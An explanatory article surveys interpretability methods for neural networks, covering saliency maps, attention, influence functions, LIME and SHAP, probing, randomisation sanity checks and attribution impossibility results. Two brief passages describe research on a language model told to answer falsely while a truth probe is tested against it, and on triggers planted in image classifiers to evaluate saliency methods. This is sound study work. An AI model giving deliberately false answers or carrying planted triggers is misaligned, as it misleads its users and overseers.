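# What saliency maps, attention, influence functions and explainable AI can show about knowledge inside neural networks

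## What it means to ask what a network knows, and where

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends more on a large collection of numbers, its weights, than on rules that a programmer wrote. Training sets the weights. The network processes an example, a formula (the loss) measures how wrong the output was, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After enough examples, the network can recognise a dog or complete a sentence about France. But a large network has billions of weights, and no one can find a fact about France by looking through them.

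Researchers have built methods to try to explain a trained network's outputs, including saliency maps, attention analysis, influence functions, and general methods such as LIME and SHAP. Most of these methods provide limited information about a single output, but people have since used them for the more ambitious task of finding out what a network knows, where in the network that knowledge is, and how it got there.

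### The parts of a network

A language model is a network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Given "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris".

The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them. It then passes these lists through dozens of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. A token's list after a given layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state of the final token, here "is", to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

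In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a set of shares that add up to one, the attention weights, and mixes in information from other tokens in those proportions. A head working on "is" might take most of its information from "France". Despite the name, attention weights are not among the weights that training sets: the head computes them afresh for every input. The other part of the layer, the feed-forward network, works on one token's hidden state at a time. Both parts add to the hidden state and leave the old contents in the sum. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, write the feed-forward step at layer $i$ as

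$$x_{i+1} = x_i + o_i$$

where $x_i$ is the hidden state going in and $o_i$ is the list of numbers that the feed-forward network contributes.

A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight. Several explanation methods instead use the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures, for example, how much the score for "Paris" would change if the numbers representing "France" changed slightly.

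### Four questions about one sentence

When the model answers "Paris", we can ask which of the five input words mattered, which layers supplied the answer, which training text taught it, and when in training the model learned it. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods by whether they assign credit to input features, training data or internal components, which roughly matches the first three questions. Answering one question rarely answers another. For example, even if "France" matters a great deal to the output, that doesn't show which layer turned it into "Paris".

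The questions about layers concern changes from one layer to the next as the model processes a single input with its weights fixed, while those about training concern changes that occur as training updates the weights. Researchers study changes over training by comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developers save during training.

Merullo and colleagues give a clear example of a model's top-scoring word changing from one layer to the next. They applied the final scoring step of GPT-2 Medium, a small and now old model, to the hidden states of its earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens. In the prompt, they gave France and Paris as a worked example and then asked for the capital of Poland. The top-scoring word was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" by the end of layer 19.

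Such layer numbers depend on the tool used to read the network. *MicroLens* (2026) applies two such tools to Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model, on prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the word "Dallas", Texas is among the top five words from about layer 7 with one tool, but only from layer 22 with the other, the logit lens.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tracks how recall of facts changes across training checkpoints of OLMo, an openly published language model. Recall levels off early for English and many other languages, and the model is more likely to recall facts that occur more often in the training text. It is harder to say when a model learns a single fact, because there may be no one decisive moment. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) therefore plots recall against the number of times the fact has appeared in training.

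Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, date when a model learns a fact. They count a fact as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's probability for the right answer, averaged over ten wordings and adjusted for chance, passes 0.6. They applied this rule to 105 checkpoints of an OLMo model and to six question formats, including sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice. If the model drew every answer from one store, a fact it could already retrieve in one format should also be retrievable in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, the fact appeared late in the other format or never appeared. The date when the model learned that Paris is the capital of France may therefore depend on whether it is tested with sentence completion or multiple choice.

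The location seems to vary with the format too. For questions about countries' official languages, Elhelo and colleagues searched for small sets of attention heads and neurons (single units of the feed-forward networks) used for one fact in one format. Switching off such a set cut accuracy on its target by 29% to 89%, and changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, by at most 8%. Their search rewarded sets separable in this way, so the result shows that format-specific parts exist, but not how much else the formats share.

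### What would count as knowing

Researchers have no agreed definition of a network's knowledge, as Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*. They define it as interactions, the joint effects of groups of input parts on the output. Under the most common working definition, which is simpler, a model knows a fact if it correctly fills in the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, trace this definition to work by Fabio Petroni and co-authors in 2019. It is easy to apply but can give inconsistent results, because a model may complete that sentence with "Berlin" and a reworded version with "Hamburg".

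Fierro and colleagues adapt a stricter definition from philosophy. Under it, a model knows a statement only if the statement is true, the model is confident of it and of whatever follows from it, and the model holds nothing that contradicts it. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed with the statement and also agreed that platypuses have fur, but it answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. It therefore meets the fill-in-the-blank standard for knowing that platypuses are mammals but not the stricter definition. The threshold of Elhelo and colleagues is somewhere between the two, because it requires consistency across wordings but only within one format.

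Fierro and colleagues also asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, whether current language models know anything. Of the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes.

All of these definitions except the one based on interactions rely on the model's answers, so they can't show where in the network the knowledge is. Locating it requires a criterion that applies to hidden states, and researchers use two. Information is decodable if someone can read it out of a hidden state, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from that state. Information is used if changing it changes the output. Researchers test this by intervening, which means altering the hidden state, running the remaining layers and checking the output. *Inference Time Causal Probing in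 LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction between whether a hidden state correlates with a property and whether manipulating that state changes the next word. A probe might well read "is in Europe" from the hidden state at "France", whether or not the model uses the continent to produce "Paris". In *MicroLens*, the U.S. state was decodable, and it was also used, because replacing Texas with California in the hidden state at "Dallas" made the model answer "Sacramento".

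Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the information a probe can read from a model differs from the information the model uses to answer. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements as true or false and to answer wrongly, and they took an existing probe that reads a statement's truth from the model's hidden states. With a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of recurring patterns, they listed the patterns the probe relied on most and the patterns to which the model's answer was most sensitive. The two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing patterns on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing patterns that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The difference was smaller over five repeats with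 fresh samples, where shared patterns averaged 10.5% and probe-only patterns 5.9%. Removing shared patterns flipped more answers in every repeat, but the result comes from one probe on one model.

The distinction also affects when a model is said to have learned something during training. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested eight checkpoints of each of six Pythia language models of different sizes. From the earliest checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps, probes recovered the target information almost perfectly. The largest model's own answers were close to chance at that point and became reliable only by the end of training. In 43 of the 48 checkpoints, pushing the hidden state along the direction that the probe reads had no more effect than a random push of equal size. These results need some caution, since they come from a single-author preprint that tried only the simplest kind of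 push. The model could be using the same information along another direction. A probe that succeeds while the model is still guessing may also be picking up a cue in the prompt. Still, dating learning by the probe would give a very different result from dating it by the push.

### Four families of method

Saliency maps were designed to show which parts of an input mattered to a trained network. For one input and a chosen output, the method gives each part of the input a score, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap. The parts are pixels in a photograph, or the five words in the running example. The basic version, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input as the score. Later versions average gradients over noisy copies of the input, or add them up along a path to the input from a neutral baseline, such as a blank image.

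Attention analysis uses the attention weights that a transformer has already computed to show, for each head in each layer, how much every token drew from every other. Engineers designed attention to move information, and people only later used it as an explanation. Readers mostly want to know which words mattered, and because each layer has its own heads, the weights also seem to show what happens at each depth of the network. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, note that attention indicates where information may travel, but not always what the information is or whether the output needed it.

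Influence functions help identify which training text taught the answer. The direct method would be to delete one training example, retrain the network from scratch and compare the outputs, then repeat this for every example. An influence function avoids retraining by using the trained weights to estimate how much a test output would change if a given training example had counted for slightly more or less. The calculation needs gradients for the training example and the test output, along with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. Statisticians first used the idea to find influential data points in linear regression.

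LIME and SHAP also score the parts of an input, but they need only the network's outputs. LIME hides random parts of the input, records how the output changes, fits a weighted sum to the results, and uses the weights as scores. SHAP, which comes from game theory, scores a word by how much the output changes when that word joins each possible subset of the others, averaged over the subsets. "The capital of France is" has 32 subsets of words, and longer inputs have far too many to try, so SHAP approximates. Both methods replace whatever they hide with a baseline, such as a grey pixel or a mask token, and the scores depend on that choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that most scores of this kind, including all those based on gradients, describe associations relative to a chosen reference. Interpreting them as causes requires further assumptions, which authors rarely state.

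None of the four was designed to compare one layer or checkpoint with the next, so using them that way is an extension that needs checking.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A heatmap for the running example might highlight "capital" and "France" and leave the other words dark. It looks right because the reader knows how a person would answer, but it would look just as right if the method had ignored the network and marked the nouns. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the network computes. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can be the worst case, as when a judge relies on the stated reasons behind a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

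An explanation can help its users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight was arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies, so they call for assessing how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. How to measure this remains unsolved. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect measures with different assumptions, and that the results vary across tasks and models.

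An explanation can at least be put to a test that it might fail. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field has relied too heavily on intuition, and that an attractive picture makes people feel they understand a network whether or not it is accurate. If any heatmap would have passed as reasonable, seeing one teaches us nothing about the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likewise requires that a check on explanations written in words be able to refute them.

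Leavitt and Morcos rewrite a vague hypothesis so that it can be tested. No result would count against the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function. Their strongest version predicts that switching off neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons, and the result that would favour it.

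We can test the claim about Poland and Warsaw the same way. If the feed-forward update at layer 19 turns a country into its capital, it should do so even in a text that has nothing to do with capitals. Merullo and colleagues saved that update and replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with it while the model processed a repeating string of unrelated words ending in a country's name, such as "table mug free China". Across countries, the correct capital rose on average from about tenth place in the model's ranking to third, and it came first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases the insertion had no real effect, which they attribute to countries that seldom appear in the training text.

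## Saliency maps on networks whose layers have been randomised

Researchers developed most saliency methods on image classifiers, networks that give a photograph a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". If a heatmap for the cat score reflects what the network has learned about cats, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing trained weights with random numbers and comparing the heatmaps before and after. Some widely used methods produced nearly the same heatmap for a trained network and a random one.

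### Four ways to compute a map

Most of the classifiers in these tests are convolutional networks. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image or the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where its pattern occurs. A function called ReLU then sets negative numbers to zero. The last layer computes a score $S_c$ for each class $c$.

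Karen Simonyan and co-authors proposed the plain gradient map in 2013. For an image $x$ it is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Close to $x$, the network behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels, and the gradient supplies the weights. The heatmap usually shows their size and drops their sign. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write out the same gradient for a network of $n$ layers as a product:

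$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = W_1^\top M_1 \, W_2^\top M_2 \cdots W_n^\top M_n \, v_c$$

Here $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, $M_l$ marks which of its units the ReLU left active for this image, and $v_c$ selects the class. The map depends on every layer's weights, but it shows only the final product, with one number for each input value. Many different sets of layers give the same product, so nobody can work out from the map what a particular layer contributed.

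Gradients have a known weakness, called saturation. If the network is already certain that it has a cat, a small change to the ears may hardly affect the score, and the ears get a low value even though the network relied on them. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, deal with this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually black, to the real one:

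$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x} \, d\alpha$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The resulting values sum to the image's class score minus the baseline's. A simpler related method, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.

Guided backpropagation, from Jost Tobias Springenberg and co-authors in 2014, alters the backward calculation itself. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only where the unit was active on the way forward. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative value that arrives from the layer above:

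$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0] \; \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0] \; R^{l+1}$$

where $f^l$ is the unit's output and $R^{l+1}$ is the arriving value. The reasoning, as *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) explains it, is that negative gradients belong to features that lower the activation the user wants to visualise. Discarding them gives a sharper picture.

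Grad-CAM, by Ramprasaath Selvaraju and co-authors, goes back only as far as the last convolutional layer. It gives each feature map $A^k$ in that layer a weight, the average gradient of the class score over the map's $Z$ positions, and adds the maps up:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The gradient here covers only the layers above the feature maps. Earlier layers still affect the result because they produce the maps. The output is a coarse grid, enlarged to the size of the photograph. For finer detail, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged grid by a guided backpropagation map.

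A variant called LayerCAM works at any layer. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) describes a version that multiplies each feature map by its gradient at every position, adds up the products and keeps the positive totals. Of all these methods, drawing one LayerCAM map per layer comes closest to following a network layer by layer. But each map shows only where in the picture the layer's activity mattered to the score, not what the layer computed from the previous layer's output.

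### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet (more than a million labelled photographs). They also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one not, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing). In cascading randomisation, they replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, redrew the heatmap, and did the same to each earlier layer in turn until no learned weights remained, which took 17 stages for Inception v3. In independent randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to find out whether the map depended on that layer.

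They compared maps in four ways. Two used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels, once with the signs of the values and once without. Of the other two, one compared local structure and the other compared the directions of edges. To see what a low score looked like, they scored gradient maps of 50 photographs against pure noise. The average score was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures.

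The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed on any network, whichever layers were random. On a network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps with trained and fully random weights.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomisation. Both measures of structure also stayed high, as did rank correlation when signs were ignored. With signs included, rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Heatmaps are commonly drawn without signs, and an analyst looking at one could easily mistake the randomised network's map for the trained one's.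 *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. In an MNIST image the background is zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape appears in the map regardless of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random vectors instead of gradients, and found that the structure of the input dominated the result.

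A separate test used networks trained on shuffled labels, without randomising their weights. A network trained this way can only memorise which label goes with which picture. These networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Their gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed clearly from those of normally trained networks. For a handwritten zero, the guided backpropagation map still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros. The integrated gradients map also kept the digit's shape, changing mainly in the sign of its values.

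Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. Its output closely resembles some saliency maps. They also show that an untrained convolutional network can produce edges. In a network with a single layer of 3×3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby filter positions are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so every pixel there gets the same value, but it changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map. This may be why even a method that responds to randomisation can leave an outline. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the map from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, as turning into a noisy edge detector and never into complete noise.

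### Why some maps ignore the later layers

For guided backpropagation there is a mathematical explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, start with a small untrained network: one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, with all weights drawn at random from a bell curve. Apart from scaling, one patch $y$ of the image contributes to the map

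$$\sum_i h(V_i) \, w_i \, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]$$

where $w_i$ is a filter and $V_i$ is the weight that connects its output at that patch to the class score. The last factor keeps only the filters that are active on the patch. Those filters all resemble the patch to some degree, so their average looks like it.

For the plain gradient, $h(V_i)$ is $V_i$. Random weights are positive about as often as negative, so the contributions cancel and leave noise, as they should for a network that has learned nothing. Guided backpropagation replaces negative $V_i$ with zero, so the contributions no longer cancel. They add up to a copy of the patch, and the patches together make a copy of the image. Nie and colleagues prove that with enough filters the whole map is approximately $x$, whichever class is being explained. For 3×3 filters on a colour image, they estimate that about a thousand filters,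 a moderate number for a modern network, are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

The paper extends the argument to deeper random networks, but the argument doesn't carry over directly to trained weights. An experiment on VGG-16, a trained ImageNet classifier, tested that case by comparing maps of one tabby cat for several classes. The plain gradient changed greatly from class to class, while guided backpropagation stayed almost the same.

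Sixt and colleagues found the same problem in more methods, for a different reason. They studied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and related techniques, which send a "relevance" score backwards through the network in place of the gradient. Several of these use a rule under which each unit hands its relevance to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Each layer then acts as a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a special form:

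$$Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_k^+ \approx c\,\gamma^\top$$

Here $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed lists of numbers. For any relevance $v$ from the later layers, the map is $c\,(\gamma^\top v)$, which is the same picture $c$ multiplied by a single number. Software rescales a heatmap before displaying it, so that number visibly changes the picture only if its sign changes.

A toy example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose every layer multiplies relevance by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). One map starts from (1, 0), standing for "cat", and another from (0, 1), standing for "dog". After one layer they are (2, 1) and (1, 2), after two (5, 4) and (4, 5), and after three (14, 13) and (13, 14), so the choice of class makes almost no difference to the relative values. Real layers differ from one another, and convolutions with overlapping filters converge more slowly than fully connected layers, but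 on VGG-16 the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were still nearly identical on the same photograph.

Sixt and colleagues tested eight methods with modified backward rules, and all but DeepLIFT failed to respond to changes in the later layers. DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the image with its activity on a reference image, and its rule lets positive and negative relevance mix at each layer. When they removed the mixing, DeepLIFT failed too. The gradient avoids this failure because its matrices contain negative entries.

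These results matter for attempts to locate knowledge by layer. A network's later layers turn its intermediate features into a decision, so a map that is insensitive to those layers can show, at best, what the earlier layers responded to.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the tasks used in the original experiments confound the results. For example, an MNIST image contains only a digit, so any map that responds to the image will tend to highlight the digit, whether the network is trained or random. The maps from the two networks might look similar only because there is nothing else to highlight. Using simple tasks of their own, they found that some of the original conclusions could be artefacts of the task.

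Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They note that these rankings disagree with rankings based on how well a map predicts the network's output. One reason is that uninformative maps of uncorrelated noise score very well on the test. Another is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. A feature map with large values will probably still contribute strongly to the output when the weights above it are random, so a faithful heatmap should keep some of its shape.

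Both objections are persuasive against using the size of the change as a measure of quality. They also weaken the case against integrated gradients, which rests largely on outlines that survive randomisation. They do little to defend guided backpropagation or positive-only LRP, because the evidence against those methods doesn't depend on randomisation. Even on an unaltered trained network, their maps for "cat" and "dog" barely differ. The proofs by Nie and colleagues and by Sixt and colleagues explain why.

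There is still a case for these methods. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) points out that researchers have successfully used them to detect spurious correlations, where a network relies on something that merely accompanies the object. It proposes reading the maps as the input information that the network used in its decision, rather than as scores for the pixels. This more modest claim might be right, but it gives up the original purpose of showing what counted towards one class and not another.

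Guided backpropagation also does well on benchmarks that give higher scores to maps that fall on the object. In Zimmermann and Loho's tests on VGG-16, it scored 0.632 on one such measure, the highest of the established methods they compared. Integrated gradients scored 0.554 and random maps 0.425. But an object's outline lies on the object, so a method that mostly redraws the image can score well without reflecting the network's decision.

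### Triggers with a known location

No one knows in advance which pixels a network relied on, so there is no correct map to compare with. To test maps anyway, researchers can add a distinctive feature, called a trigger, to some of the training images and change those images' labels, so that the network learns to give a particular answer whenever the trigger appears. A good map for that answer should then highlight the trigger.

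Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers of three kinds: small patches, changes to the style of the whole image, and natural objects. They tried 16 attribution and saliency methods on images that already contained a trigger, and the methods still often failed to identify it. Someone looking for an unknown fault in a real network would have a harder task, because they wouldn't know which images to look at. This test gives stronger evidence about the methods' usefulness than randomisation does, although a planted shortcut may not resemble what networks learn from ordinary data.

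### How researchers use the test now

Randomisation has become a standard check for new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies the cascading version to a new transformer for images and reports how far the correlation with the original map falls. Methods that modify the backward rules are now known to risk failing the check, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives guided backpropagation as its example. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) still uses a variant of guided backpropagation, on the grounds that it gives a clearer picture than the gradient. According to Nie and colleagues, the picture is clear because it is largely a copy of the photograph.

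Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, used the test in a study of whether larger models give better maps. They compared 11 vision models, from 7 million to 303 million parameters, on one set of pet photographs and two of chest X-rays. For each model they drew maps with five methods and measured how well these matched outlines of the animal or the diseased area. Of 90 comparisons between models of different sizes in the same family, 48 showed no significant difference. A smaller model matched or beat the largest in 31, and the largest was best in 11. Most of the differences were small.

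The scores were also low in absolute terms. One measure takes as many of the highest-valued pixels as the outline contains and calculates the share that fall inside it. The animals fill about 30% of the average pet photograph, so choosing pixels at random would score about 0.30. Plain gradient maps scored between 0.32 and 0.37, although nearly all the models classified the photographs almost perfectly. But a low score may mean either that the map is poor or that the network is relying on the background, in which case an accurate map would also score badly.

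Cedro and Chlebus reset ten randomly chosen layers and reported one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, so a score of 1 means the maps are uncorrelated. Plain gradient maps scored 0.79 for ResNet-18 and 0.89 for the much deeper ResNet-101. For ResNet-50, the score was 0.85 when they trained the network from scratch and 0.998 when they started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. They conclude that pretraining makes the maps depend more on learned weights.

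That seems a fair reading, but the maps improved only slightly with greater dependence. Between the two versions of ResNet-50, the gradient map's agreement with the animals' outlines rose from 0.33 to 0.37. Within the pretrained version, Grad-CAM changed least of the five methods under randomisation (0.90) and agreed best with the outlines (0.46). Its coarse, smooth maps may partly explain both results. Ranking the methods by how much their maps changed would here have put the best-localised one last, which supports the objection by Binder and colleagues.

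*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations that produce heatmaps, rather than the heatmaps themselves. It treats each calculation as a collection of weighted paths from the output to the pixels, and measures the distance between the paths in two networks. Under cascading randomisation, this distance separates trained from random networks even where their heatmaps look alike, so similar heatmaps can come from different calculations.

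If a method passes the randomisation test, its maps depend on the network's weights. This is necessary for explaining a trained network, but a method can meet the condition without explaining anything. Suppose a program used the weights to seed a random-number generator and coloured the pixels with the output. Changing any weight would produce an unrelated picture, so the program would pass every version of the test, even though its pictures would show nothing about what the network had learned.

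Even a well-founded map may be unable to show where knowledge is. Sundararajan and co-authors designed integrated gradients so that two networks computing the same function always get the same map, even if they differ inside. Suppose one network detects ears in its third layer and another in its tenth, but their scores agree on every possible image. Randomising either network's weights would change its map, but the two original maps would be identical, so neither would show which layer detects the ears.

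## LIME, SHAP and the limits of one score per input

Drawing a gradient map requires access to the network's weights. LIME and SHAP need only its outputs, so they also work on models whose weights are private and on models without gradients, such as decision trees. A feature of the input may be a word, a patch of a photograph or an applicant's income. Both methods give each feature one score, but models that behave very differently can get identical scores.

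### Fitting a line around one input

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It assumes that even a complicated model is roughly linear close to any one input. To explain a photograph, LIME first divides it into patches of similar pixels, known as superpixels. It then makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and describes each copy by a list $z$ that has a 1 for every visible patch and a 0 for every hidden one. The network scores each copy for the class of interest, and copies closer to the original get a larger weight $\pi(z)$. In a common version, LIME then finds the numbers $w_0, w_1, w_2, \ldots$ that minimise

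$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

The first part is the weighted squared error of a linear model that predicts the network's output $f(z)$ from the list of visible patches. The second part penalizes large coefficients. The coefficient $w_j$ becomes the score of patch $j$. For a table of numbers, LIME can add random noise to the values instead of hiding them.

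### Averaging over subsets

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are present. With $d$ features in total, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

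where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is the change in output when $j$ joins $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. If the features joined one at a time in random order, $\phi_j$ would be the average change at the moment $j$ joined.

A credit model can't run with the income field missing, so someone has to decide what a feature's absence means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes three common choices: replacing absent features with fixed baseline values, averaging the model's output over values drawn from a reference dataset, and averaging it only over cases that match the features still present. The last two agree only if the features are independent.

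The difference can be large. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but in the data the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the second choice gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5 and $x_2$ a score of zero. The third gives both 0.25, because knowing $x_2$ is enough to know $x_1$. An analyst might want either answer, but only the second choice shows which input the model reads.

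When there are too many subsets to try, a popular version called KernelSHAP samples some of them and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. It chooses the weights so that the model's coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

### Three rules with the same scores

Suppose a model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and we want to explain its output for (1, 1) using a baseline of 0. The table gives the output of three rules the model might follow for each subset of inputs.

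| Inputs present | $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | $x_1$ OR $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Input $x_1$ can join either the empty set or the set containing $x_2$, and the formula gives each case a weight of one half. Its Shapley value under the three rules is

$$\text{AND: } \tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0) = 0.5$$
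$$\text{average: } \tfrac12(0.5-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.5) = 0.5$$
$$\text{OR: } \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1) = 0.5$$

By symmetry, $x_2$ also gets 0.5 under each rule. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which rule the network learned, or what would happen if $x_1$ changed to 0. The output would fall by 1 under AND, by 0.5 under the average, and not at all under OR. Integrated gradients also give the same scores for AND and the average, if we write AND as the product $x_1x_2$.

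LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights copies by their closeness to the original input. If all four rows of the table have equal weight and there is no penalty on the coefficients, they are 0.5 for every rule. If each hidden input halves a copy's weight, they become 0.67 for AND, 0.5 for the average and 0.33 for OR. This separates the three rules, but a plain sum in which each input adds 0.67 now gets the same coefficients as AND. Interaction scores avoid this confusion by scoring groups of inputs as well, but they make the list of scores much longer.

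### What a score implies about changing an input

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this kind of ambiguity is general. Their theorem covers any method with two properties. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

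An attribution method is linear, in the theorem's sense, if it gives a model that adds up separate functions of each feature the same scores it would give those functions on their own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but the theorem does not cover LIME.

The theorem concerns what happens to the output when one feature changes by up to some amount $\delta$ and the others stay fixed. A loan applicant, for example, may want to know whether a higher credit score would help. Suppose an analyst uses a feature's score to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the analyst's chance of being right when the first is true, and sensitivity is the chance of being right when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then for every decision rule

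$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves equality, so no way of reading the score has a better guarantee than guessing. A class of models is "rich enough" if it contains models that behave either way near $x$ and, elsewhere, continue in any way made of two linear pieces. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size qualify. The theorem also requires some of the baseline to lie outside the range of changes being considered, as a black image usually does.

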